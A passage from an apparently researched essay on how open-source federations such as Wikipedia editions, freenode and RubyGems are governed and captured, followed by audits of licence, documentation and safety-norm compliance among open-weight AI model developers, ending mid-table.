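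The signatories that look after shared projects include the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, WordPress.org, the research group EleutherAI and the model hub Hugging Face. Apache, Debian and the Open Source Initiative are not on the list. The letter gives only the organisations' names, so a WordPress volunteer can't tell from it who decided that WordPress.org should sign.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, never signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He thought a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do little about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as limits on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, both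 of which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to deploy. People who fully support open-source software could take either side of that question.

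On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio, because someone can download it, rename it and build it into another product. The chairs also cite an American developer's finding that a new open model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools, and they warn that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

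The companies' replies show why they use these models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. Both run the models themselves and have paid the developers nothing. DoorDash thought replacing one model would take six months.

The chairs made twelve recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They therefore share the letter's support for open weights and object mainly to the models' Chinese origin. The administration was by then considering a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese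 models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### A test for outside issues

A federation can decide whether to take a public position by working through three steps:

1. Ask whether the decision would change what members may do to carry out the written purpose. If it wouldn't, the issue is an outside one and the movement stays silent.
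2. Cut everything from the proposed statement that isn't about that effect, including praise for a party, a company or a country.
3. Put the rest to the members, and require the same large majority as for changing the purpose itself. If the vote fails, supporters can still speak under their own names or through a separate body, as Mann's charity did.

The third step is slow, so a movement that expects trouble from legislators could vote in advance to authorise its board to oppose a particular kind of law. The test doesn't apply to decisions a movement can't avoid, such as whether to accept a sponsor or obey a sanctions law. The movement can only explain those decisions plainly.

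| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| AA supports a higher tax on spirits | Outside, because members can carry AA's message whatever the tax |
| Wikipedia opposes a law that makes it answerable for users' links | Inside, if editors approve it by a large majority |
| The Linux Foundation opposes a ban on publishing model weights | Inside, since it hosts open AI projects |
| The Linux Foundation calls for American leadership in AI | Outside, since its contributors live all over the world |

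The July letter combines the last two proposals. The Linux Foundation could have signed a shorter letter that opposed a ban on publishing or using open weights and left out American leadership, distillation and whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Contributors in Beijing and Berlin could have supported that letter as easily as those in Boston, but it would probably have had less influence in Washington, where competition with China was the main reason for considering a ban.

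## Recognising a takeover and leaving when it succeeds

A faction or company can take over a federation without persuading most of its members, because it needs only the few assets that members can't easily replace. An open-source licence covers the code but not those assets.

| Asset | What a captor can do with it | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | Block critics, delete their work and appoint allies | One person makes nearly all the appointments, or people lose access without an explanation |
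| Domain name | Send every visitor to a different server | A private owner acquires the name, and members can't see the contract |
| Trademark | Stop everyone else from using the name | Somebody registers the name personally or starts sending legal letters about it |
| Money | Decide who gets paid to do the work | A funder's deadline hurries a decision, or the accounts stop appearing |
| Directory | Hide a group or project from newcomers | Officials add conditions for a listing that their critics can't meet |

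Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A volunteer may make all the appointments because nobody else will, and a careful administrator removes old accounts that a thief could use. The signs are more worrying when one person or company collects several of these assets and doesn't answer questions about it.

Whoever captures an asset may hold it for years before using it against anyone. Members often notice only when critics start to lose access, and by then the people who could have reversed the decision may have lost access too.

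### The Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian edition of Wikipedia opened in February 2003. Its founding editors gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took their place. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs what happened next from 15 interviews with editors, other volunteers and Wikimedia staff.

On Wikipedia, bureaucrats are editors who can appoint administrators, and for a time the leader of the new group was practically the only active one on the Croatian edition. Another member built a personal following and set up private chat channels, where the group agreed its positions before presenting them in public. He gave administrator posts to friends and installed two "checkusers", who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and are supposed to catch people using several accounts at once.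 According to one interviewee, a checkuser later fabricated this data.

From at least 2011, the group blocked editors who objected and slanted articles towards the Croatian far right. Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's wartime fascist regime murdered prisoners, called it a labour camp. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the bias, citing a rule against hate speech.

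People outside the edition knew about the problem for years. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, dates editors' first complaints to about 2007 and the first press reports to 2010. In 2013 editors raised the matter on Meta, the site where Wikimedia's communities discuss shared business, but Meta had no effective way to deal with the leadership of a whole edition. Local editors tried several times to win back control. The leading administrator, known as Kubura, was using false accounts to manipulate elections, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

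In November 2020, Kubura was banned from all Wikimedia sites after a discussion open to editors from any of them. New administrators took over. The following year, the Wikimedia Foundation published a report by an anonymous outside expert, who warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

### Why the Serbian edition fared better

The expert partly blamed the decision to create separate national editions in what is largely one language, which let editors sort themselves by political outlook and cost each edition some of the disagreement that keeps articles balanced. Kharazian and colleagues found this explanation incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions were separate too and nobody had taken them over. They identified three conditions that together left the Croatian edition open to capture.

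| Condition | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable target | About 4 million devices a month, and readers who responded to nationalist stories | The same |
| Closed leadership early on | Newcomers needed the core group's favour to gain a post | A founder offered administrator rights after a month of editing and bureaucrat rights after two |
| Few formal rules | No written procedure for removing an administrator, even in June 2021 | Rules for removing administrators, and voters needed a three-month-old account and recent edits |

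The Bosnian edition was too small to be worth capturing. The original Serbo-Croatian edition had more readers than the Bosnian one, but it attracted people who were tired of national quarrels. One interviewee called it a place for "outcasts".

In this model, a valuable edition is at high risk if it has both a closed leadership and few formal rules, and at medium risk if it has only one. The Serbian edition also had an active local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, which did not control articles, but its public work made it harder for a takeover to go unnoticed.

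Kharazian and colleagues make a plausible case, but comparing two editions can't show which difference mattered most. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition would probably have had more editors to resist a takeover anyway. The story about generous early appointments comes from one of the people who made them, and two of the former Croatian administrators didn't reply to interview requests. Handing out powerful posts after two months could also have helped an organised group of nationalists get in, and the researchers think the practice worked only because the Serbian edition had rules limiting what administrators could do.

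More recent events have weakened the comparison. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six editors of the Serbian edition, some of them administrators, without giving public reasons. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but an experienced editor said that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and didn't appear to be working together. The bans don't prove that a faction had captured the Serbian edition, but they make it a weaker example of how to prevent capture.

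### freenode

freenode was a chat network where many open-source projects held their daily discussions. Volunteers ran it. In May 2021 it had roughly 75,000 to 90,000 users, according to Salter (2021), in *Freenode IRC staff resign en masse after takeover by Korea’s “crown prince”*.

In 2017, Andrew Lee, founder of the internet privacy company Private Internet Access, had bought freenode's domain name and some other assets through a holding company. Libera Chat, which the departing staff later founded, says the volunteers were uneasy but received assurances that Lee's company would have no influence on operations. One blogger, in *the whole freenode kerfluffle* (2021), accuses the head of staff, Christel Dahlskjaer, of misleading the others about Lee's legal authority over the domains.

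In early 2021 an advertisement for Shells, another of Lee's companies, appeared on freenode's home page. Dahlskjaer resigned without telling the staff why, and they elected Tom Wesley to replace her. According to Packet Storm's *Freenode IRC Staff Resign En Masse After Takeover By Koreas Crown Prince*, Lee says the staff harassed her into leaving, and they deny it. Lee took down the blog post in which the staff announced the changes. He also gave his own people administrator access to the network, as Rickard recounts in *The Fall of Freenode*.

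The volunteers had been preparing a replacement as a precaution. On 19 May many of them resigned and opened Libera Chat, which belongs to a Swedish non-profit association whose staff all hold equal stakes. Ubuntu, CentOS and other well-known projects soon moved there. freenode then took over hundreds of channels from the people who ran them. In *Freenode is dead. Long live IRC?*, Geerling thought the operators had probably lost their channels for mentioning Libera Chat. The seizures gave undecided projects another reason to leave. In June, freenode switched to new software and dropped its users' registrations, so even people who wanted to stay had to sign up again.

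Lee legally owned the domain, so the staff had little chance of keeping it. They could have seen the danger in 2017, when a private owner acquired the domain and could then decide where every user connected. For four years nothing bad happened, and the assurances seemed good enough.

### RubyGems

RubyGems and Bundler are programs that install packages of shared code for the programming language Ruby. They get the packages from RubyGems.org, a service that the American non-profit Ruby Central funds and operates. In 2021 Ruby Central merged with Ruby Together, which had funded much of the work on the programs. According to *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025), the merger agreement didn't give Ruby Central control of the programs. But their code was on GitHub, a site for storing and editing code, in the same account as private tools for running the service.

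Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) uses internal messages and access logs to reconstruct the dispute:

- **3 June 2025.** André Arko, a long-standing maintainer, gave up his paid advisory role at Ruby Central in protest at a conference speaker. He kept a second paid job as a backup for emergencies on the service.
- **August.** Ruby Central wanted to save the $48,000 a year that the backup job cost. Arko offered to cover the work in return for access to the service's download logs.
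- **25 August.** Arko announced rv, a tool that might eventually replace RubyGems and Bundler. Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, was leaving and also worked on it. The next day Marty Haught, Ruby Central's open-source director, told colleagues that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal.
- **10 September.** At Haught's request, the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata made Haught an owner of the GitHub account and took ownership away from Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde.
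- **16 September.** Shibata restored their ownership. Ruby Central asked the three not to remove him or Haught, and they didn't.
- **18 September.** Ruby Central's board decided to end Arko's and Giddins's access. Haught removed both of them from the account, along with Emde and another maintainer, David Rodríguez.

The next day Ellen Dash, who had also lost her access, published her own account and called the events a "hostile takeover". The two sides disagree about most of what matters:

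| Question | Ruby Central | The removed maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the right to control the account? | Ruby Central needed control because the account could change a service it was responsible for | The people who maintained the code, under the projects' own policies |
| Why did Ruby Central act? | Two people with powerful access had left, and attacks on package services were increasing | Sponsors, especially the company Shopify, wanted Arko out |
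| What happened on 10 September? | Three people lost ownership, and Rodríguez gained access | Dash says every other maintainer lost their place |
| Was the removal on 18 September deliberate? | The board meant to suspend two people's right to change code, and Haught removed four people entirely by mistake | Ruby Central broke a truce while the maintainers were negotiating new rules |

The access logs support Ruby Central on the third question. Richard Schneeman, who joined after the removals, wrote its report when he was the only member of its open-source committee. He admits several mistakes, including not telling people why they had lost access, but he isn't independent.

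The evidence on whether sponsors pressured Ruby Central is mixed. Its executive director denied that funding depended on the removals, and a former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues had assured him that Shopify made no threat. But Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, wrote that the organisation had faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose funding. A sponsor could have asked for better security without naming anyone, and the board could then have seen Arko's removal as the quickest way to satisfy that sponsor.

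Arko's request for the logs also counted against him. Ruby Central says that on 17 September he offered to leave quietly in exchange for a licence to resell them. Arko says he wanted only information about which companies used which packages, and no personal data.

Six maintainers left, and in early October they announced gem.coop, which copies packages from RubyGems.org and was meant to become a full alternative. On 17 October Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created Ruby, announced that his core team would take over the code of RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central kept RubyGems.org and would help manage the two programs. *Ruby Core Team Assumes Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the departed maintainers said nobody had consulted them, but later offered to transfer all their rights to Matsumoto to end the dispute.

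Ruby Central had a good claim to the servers but a much weaker one to the code. As Arko pointed out, it could have copied the code and secured its own copy. It gave up ownership of the code within a month, which suggests it hadn't needed that ownership. However, the maintainers wanted existing administrators to decide who else could become one, which is another way for a small group to keep control. According to Ruby Central, Arko himself had removed its previous representative from the account in February 2025.

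Ruby Central also overlooked the service's cloud computing account. On 30 September, twelve days after the board's decision, Arko told Haught that he still had access to it. Ruby Central investigated and found no evidence that anyone had compromised the service.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways for people to respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". Exit can strengthen voice, since leaders listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but it can also weaken voice if the most demanding members go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of pressing the railway to improve, and the railway could count on government money to cover its losses.

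Similarly, many editors of the Croatian Wikipedia gave up, and some moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one interviewee described as a project for "refugees". Their departure left the ruling group with fewer opponents. The group lost few readers, because the Croatian edition kept its web address and its place in search results.

A rough calculation shows how ease of leaving limits what leaders can do. Suppose moving to a fork would take a contributor 40 hours, and he looks four years ahead. He will stay as long as he loses less than 10 hours a year to bad leadership. In general, if leaving takes c hours and a member looks T years ahead, he will tolerate losing up to c / T hours a year. If leaving takes only 4 hours, the limit falls to one hour a year with the same four-year horizon.

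The work needed to leave limits penalties in the same way. An offender who can leave with 4 hours' work has no reason to accept a penalty that would take him 20. Easy exit therefore protects members from bad leaders, but it also lets offenders avoid penalties from good ones.

How hard it is to leave also depends on how many others have left. The first person to leave a chat network has nobody to talk to, but the reason to follow grows as more people move. This may be why freenode seemed stable for years and then lost its main projects within weeks, once the staff had left together and given everyone an obvious place to go.

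It is hard to measure how often the threat of a fork restrains leaders, because a threat that works leaves no fork to study. The best evidence comes from forks that ended in a settlement. In December 2014 developers of Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, started a fork called io.js because they were unhappy with how the company Joyent controlled the project. The two projects merged the following year under a new foundation, with developers making the technical decisions. But a company may also ignore the threat. In August 2023 users of Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, warned its owner, HashiCorp, that they would fork the program unless it restored the open-source licence it had just dropped. HashiCorp didn't, so the users started the fork that became OpenTofu.

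### What people can take with them

| Split | What moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| An AA group divides | Some members, the meeting format and the AA name | The old group's room, money and listing |
| LibreOffice leaves OpenOffice.org, 2010 | The code, many developers and most Linux users | The name, the website, Oracle's money and many Windows users |
| Devuan leaves Debian, 2014 | A copy of the code and a small number of developers and users | The name, the money, the servers and nearly all the developers |
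| Libera Chat leaves freenode, 2021 | Most of the staff, many large projects and their users | The name, the domain and the user registrations |
| OpenTofu leaves Terraform, 2023 | The last open-source version of the code, company backers and some users | The name, HashiCorp's staff and money, and its online registry |
| gem.coop leaves RubyGems.org, 2025 | Six maintainers and copies of the packages | The name, the service, its funding and nearly all the users |

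AA groups split more easily than any of the others, since the people who leave can keep the AA name. A split therefore seldom harms the movement, and members who can't stand each other can all stay in it. Larger AA bodies can't split as easily. Sección México, for example, kept its meetings but lost official recognition and never got a licence to publish AA's books.

LibreOffice began after the software company Oracle bought Sun Microsystems, which had led the development of the free office suite OpenOffice.org. In September 2010 a group of OpenOffice.org contributors set up the Document Foundation and invited Oracle to join and donate the OpenOffice.org name. Oracle declined and asked members of the project's council who had joined the foundation to resign their seats. The foundation then had to raise its own money, and supporters gave €50,000 in eight days in early 2011.

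Distributors of Linux systems soon replaced OpenOffice.org with LibreOffice, so millions of users did not have to choose between them. Oracle gave up on OpenOffice.org in 2011 and passed the code and the name to Apache. Apache OpenOffice changed little after 2014, but people kept downloading it. In 2020, ten years after most of the active developers had left, the old name was still attracting users, and the Document Foundation published an open letter asking Apache to tell them about LibreOffice.

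OpenTofu had wealthier supporters. More than 140 companies joined it within six weeks, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Several of them sold services built on Terraform, and they promised to pay for the equivalent of 18 full-time developers for at least five years. HashiCorp restricted its registry of Terraform add-ons to its own product, so OpenTofu had to build another. The Linux Foundation took in the project, which made it harder for a sponsoring company to do later what HashiCorp had done. The fork gave users an alternative, but Terraform kept its new licence and many of its customers.

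Debian's split was over systemd, a program that starts and supervises the other programs on a Linux computer. Critics thought systemd did too much and would become impossible to replace. In February 2014 Debian's technical committee divided evenly, and its chair used his casting vote to make systemd the default. That November, developers decided in a general vote that they didn't need to take a formal position. Some critics then announced Devuan, a version of Debian without systemd, and published its first stable release in 2017.

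Devuan takes most of its packages from Debian unchanged and modifies only those that depend on systemd. A few volunteers can therefore maintain it, but they depend on the project they left. Debian had not been taken over, since the dissenters had lost an argument under rules that most developers accepted. The fork let them use the system they wanted without forcing anyone else to. Debian kept the money and nearly all of the people, so the threat of a split had given the critics little power.

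In these examples, forks did best when the people doing the work left together and users could switch easily. Users of freenode only had to type in a new address. Ruby programmers' tools connect to RubyGems.org by default, so most users would stay there without deciding to. These examples are among the best-known forks. Most others attract few users and soon stop, and hardly anyone writes about them.

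### Forks that escape the rules

People can also use a fork to escape rules worth keeping. In 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, who had led Wikimedia's Russian chapter, announced Ruwiki, a copy of the Russian Wikipedia that would follow Russian law. Ruwiki kept most of the articles unchanged but rewrote many on sensitive subjects, such as the war in Ukraine. Wikipedia's licence allows both the copying and the rewriting. The Russian Wikipedia's editors blocked Medeyko from their site, but they had no control over Ruwiki.

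The victims of a takeover usually want to keep a community together, so they need their colleagues, their users and, if possible, the name. Someone avoiding the rules may need only a copy of the work. Ruwiki didn't need Wikipedia's editors to agree with it, and Gab already had its own users when other Mastodon servers blocked it. Losing a name or a listing therefore seriously penalises people who depend on the movement's audience, but hardly affects those who have another audience or don't want one.

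If a federation publishes regular copies of its work and gives the name to an independent holder, a large group can leave a captured project without losing much, but a single offender who leaves still loses his accounts, his listing and the use of the name.

### Safeguards against capture

Dividing assets among separate holders would have helped in two of these cases. If freenode's staff had put the domain into an association like Libera Chat's in 2017, Lee could have sponsored the network without being able to take it over. If RubyGems had kept its public code and its private server tools in different accounts, Ruby Central could have closed a departing employee's access to the servers without touching the code. Debian already divides its assets this way, with Software in the Public Interest holding much of its money and its American trademark while developers run the archive. But each extra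 holder is another person or body that can refuse, delay or forget to renew something.

Members also need to know who holds which permissions. GitHub shows a person's role only to people who have access, so outsiders couldn't check either side's claims about RubyGems. Ruby Central couldn't see the logs until Haught became an owner of the account, and it had no written procedure for removing the access of someone who left. In its report, Ruby Central now recommends that anyone who loses access be told what changed, why, whether the change is permanent and whom to ask. It also suggests announcing a sensitive change in front of colleagues before making it. Both steps are easy, and either might have prevented the accidental removals.

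Rules for removing administrators need to exist before anyone wants to use them. Emde proposed such rules for RubyGems on 14 September, four days after he lost his own ownership rights. They were based on the rules of another project, Homebrew, and might have worked well, but by then Ruby Central saw them as a way for Arko to get his access back. Minimum conditions for voters, like those on the Serbian Wikipedia, are also useful, because a removal vote doesn't help if the administrator can create the voters.

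When a faction controls both the official positions and the elections, members may need an outside body that can intervene. The Croatian Wikipedia had the wider Wikimedia movement, although it took seven years to act after the 2013 complaint. The Ruby community had Matsumoto, who had standing because he created the language. freenode's staff had nobody to appeal to, so they left.

An outside body with this power introduces some central control, and it can misuse the power or be captured itself. The Wikimedia Foundation has used global bans sparingly. It banned 93 users between 2012 and September 2021, including seven from mainland China whose case it had just announced, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). It had a serious reason for secrecy in the mainland China case, because it feared that people might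 threaten or persecute volunteers with access to personal data. But Serbian editors could not judge whether the 2026 bans stopped a takeover or removed useful colleagues by mistake.

A federation could limit the danger by giving the outside body only a few temporary powers. The body might be allowed to suspend administrators, preserve the records and organise a new election within three months, but not to choose the winners or edit the work. It could also show confidential evidence to a few trusted members from other groups. AA has no such body and may have less need for one, because a faction that takes over a single AA group gains very little.

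## How well open-weight developers keep their norms

People who build and share open-weight models never agreed on anything like AA's Traditions. Their norms come from licences, hub rules, company promises and the habits of online groups:

- Credit the people whose models and data you built on.
- Pass on the licence terms that came with them.
- Document the model, so that others know what went into it and what it is for.
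- Respect use restrictions, such as a ban on surveillance.
- Honour public safety pledges.
- Follow the rules of the hub where you publish.

Researchers can measure crediting, licensing and documentation fairly well, because developers leave public records on Hugging Face and GitHub. Researchers know much less about what people do with a model after downloading it.

### Licence terms from dataset to application

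Most AI applications depend on other people's work. Someone publishes a dataset, someone else trains a model on it, and a programmer builds the model into an application. In July 2026 Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 of these chains. They used the training data that developers declare on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for programs whose code loads the resulting models.

They sorted licences by what each one requires. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, require little more than credit. Copyleft and sharealike licences require anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same terms. AI-specific licences, such as Meta's for its Llama models, restrict how people may use a model.

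In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no clear licence, which by default means that its owner keeps all rights. In the other 87,639 chains, permissive terms lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Terms in every category with heavier obligations lasted less than 7% of the time. Sharealike terms, for example, lasted in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%).

AI-specific and copyleft terms disappeared at different points:

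| Licence category | Survived from dataset to model | Survived from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |

If the steps from dataset to model and from model to application were independent, AI-specific terms on a dataset would reach the application in only 0.558 × 0.042 ≈ 2.3% of cases. Copyleft terms probably survive more often in applications because programmers have dealt with them for decades and have tools that check for them. They have no such tools for a ban on surveillance. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence.

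The 95.1% figure for permissive terms is weak evidence that developers follow them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, found that permissive licences made up 91.1% of the licences on applications. Programmers who chose licences as usual, without reading the model's terms, would therefore match a permissive model about nine times in ten.

The 2025 audit also suggests that programmers hardly notice when a model has restrictions. AI-specific licences made up 0.2% of all the licences in the applications it covered, and only 0.4% of those in applications that used a model with such a licence. The July 2026 study's figure of 4.2% is about ten times as high, probably because that study covered only models with declared training data and left out applications with no clear licence.

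In the 2025 audit, 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Most of these developers could have complied by choosing a different licence, since a prototype tool could find a compatible one for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. Jewitt and colleagues think that developers who encounter terms they can't satisfy may label their own work permissive. That must happen sometimes, but it can't be the main reason restrictive terms are replaced.

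### What licence labels cannot show

A changed licence label doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Many applications contain only the model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers are arguably not distributing the model, so they may be free to put an MIT licence on their own code. Courts haven't settled whether a trained model counts as a modified version of its training data. If it doesn't, a sharealike licence on a dataset may not bind someone who trains a model on it.

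Labels also don't record how people use a model. Perhaps none of the 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's licence has anything to do with surveillance, and a company that kept the licence could be ignoring its terms.

A dataset's licence label can also be false from the start and mislead anyone who checks it. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence, which allows free use, but the books' authors and publishers had never granted one. Developers trained well-known models on it before a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

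The sample of chains is also not random, because it covers popular models whose developers name their training data. Those developers may be more careful than most, or just more open.

### Licence texts, tools and habit

Even permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, require anyone who passes on the software to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, which names the owner. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked in February whether developers did this. They scanned the files of each dataset, model and application in supply chains where all three had permissive labels.

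| What the files contained | 1,015 datasets | 4,077 models | 16,408 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The text of the licence named on the label was missing from 95.8% of the models. Large organisations did no better. Only seven of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, including Microsoft and Google, had both the licence text and a notice.

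The two sites' tools probably explain much of the gap. When somebody starts a project on GitHub, the site offers a menu of licences and writes the chosen one into a file. Hugging Face records the choice only as a tag on the model's page, so users have to add the required text themselves. Programmers have also come to expect a licence file in any serious project, while people who share models have not.

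The table somewhat overstates the difference between the sites. To enter the sample, a model needed only a permissive tag, while an application needed a permissive licence that the scan could find in its files. This excluded most applications without a licence file. In the audit's full collection, 60.2% of applications had a licence file, which is still about nine times the 6.6% of models that had one.

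GitHub's menu helps programmers license their own work but doesn't remind them to credit other people's. Jewitt and colleagues found that applications repeated a model's copyright notice in only 121 (5.75%) of the 2,104 cases where the model they used had complete licence documents. Model developers did somewhat better with datasets, keeping the notice in 16 of 58 cases (28%).

These searches looked for the exact wording of the notice, so they would have missed a thank-you or a link. Every application's code also names the model it loads, which gives the model's makers a little credit. But the results fit the same pattern, in which people mostly follow the norms that the site handles for them and skip those they would have to remember. Similarly, Apache's developers barely mentioned a quarter of its written rules.

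### Models built on other models

Developers often fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds family trees from records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, with each fine-tuned model as the child of the one it came from.

Fine-tuners kept the original model's licence in about 85% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, a much better record than application developers have with restrictive terms. Many of the parent models had permissive licences, which are easy to keep. Hugging Face's training software also helps, because it automatically copies the parent's licence tag to the new model.

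When the licence did change, it usually became looser. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include Google's terms, which forbid uses such as sexual chatbots. When fine-tuners replaced this licence, their most common choices were Apache and MIT, which contain no such limits. The researchers found an order for the twenty most common licences, running roughly from restrictive to permissive, that matched the direction of 84% of all the changes.

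That figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers chose the order that fitted best, and even random changes would fit the best order more than half the time. The order is also untidy, since it places the permissive MIT licence before the restrictive Llama 3.3 licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. But developers who chose licences carelessly would produce much the same pattern, because Apache and MIT are the licences people know.

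Documentation gets thinner as models pass from one developer to the next. A model card is a page that describes a model's training, intended uses and limits. About 67% of the models had one, with a median length of 238 words. On average, a derived model's card was half as long as the card for the model it was based on, and about 30% of the cards for derived models contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". The cards that Hugging Face's training software generates list the technical settings accurately, but they say "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations until the developer fills them in. Counting cards would therefore record developers as having documented their models even if they never filled in those sections.

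Few developers disclose their sources. A February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that in August 2025 only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had declared training data, and 29.6% named the model they came from. Some of the models that named no parent were trained from scratch, and many others were probably experiments that nobody else used. Even among models that at least one user had liked, and the ancestors of those models, Jewitt and colleagues could link only about 26% to a known dataset.

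### What image-model creators care about

Audits can't explain why people keep some norms and ignore others. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image-generating models, 17 of them as a hobby. Most fine-tune a published model on pictures of something they like, such as anime characters or 1980s fashion. The researchers showed them a guideline based on the safety rules of Civitai, a hub mostly for image models, and asked how they would apply it.

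Twelve of the 19 wanted hubs to act firmly against models that could cause serious harm, such as those that produce sexual images of children. The other seven had doubts about strict rules. They were willing to avoid obvious harm but couldn't promise that a model was safe, because they didn't know what had gone into the original model and couldn't control what users did later. One had found pornographic images that somebody had made with his model against his wishes. Several thought the guideline was too vague to follow. They wanted to know which pictures they could train on, but its advice was mostly to take care.

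Other creators had more influence on them. Seventeen relied heavily on a community, usually a group on the chat service Discord, for advice, testing and feedback. Some groups had rules of their own, mainly about giving credit and not copying, and could remove a member who copied another's model. One creator said for anyone serious, being flagged by the group was "a big step that nobody is ready to take".

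But these rules mainly protected members from one another. A hobbyist who copies a friend's model may lose his place in the group, but the groups didn't strictly enforce bans on models that produce explicit harmful images unless a member was the victim. Creators also often trained on artists' pictures without checking the licence, and the artists weren't in the group to complain. One creator said that affordable licensed images were so hard to find that copying them from the web felt unavoidable. Yet nine worried that rival creators would take attention away from their own models.

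Kang and colleagues showed the interviewees a form for disclosing the models, data and people behind their work. Many saw it chiefly as a way to avoid blame for misuse or to attract users, and some didn't want to reveal all their sources.

The researchers conclude that community norms shape creators' sense of responsibility more than platform policy does. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They recruited partly through Discord, so they were likely to meet people who belonged to groups there, and they name only four interviewees who put their group's rules ahead of a hub's. People who make language models may also behave differently. The study does reveal a gap in the audits, though. Six creators shared some models only in private channels, where no survey of Hugging Face or GitHub would find them.

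### Deepfakes and models without safeguards

Counts of harmful models give some idea of how well people follow use restrictions and hub rules. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to produce pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Most were on Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025. Many of the models were meant for sexual images, and probably few of the women had consented.

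Other developers take a language model that refuses dangerous requests and remove or weaken its safety training. Bahrad Sokhansanj counted more than 8,600 uploads of this kind in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). In his tests, a sample of the modified models complied with about 80% of harmful requests, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. Many of the uploads repackage the same models, so there are fewer distinct models than uploads.

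Whether removing safeguards breaks a rule depends on the licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid it, but the Apache licence, which the Chinese company Alibaba uses for many of its Qwen models, allows any modification. Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model without safeguards, such as testing defences or writing crime fiction, but a deepfake model of a private person is much harder to defend.

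Both counts are more than a year old and are probably too low by now. They are small next to the roughly two million models on Hugging Face, but that is not very reassuring, because even if 99.9% of developers left safeguards alone, anyone who wanted a capable model without them could still download one from the rest. The norm of crediting sources, by contrast, would be working well if 90% of developers followed it.

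### The 2026 safety pledges

Companies made two sets of public safety promises in autumn 2026. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #83* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies joined.

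| Developer | Open-weight models | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
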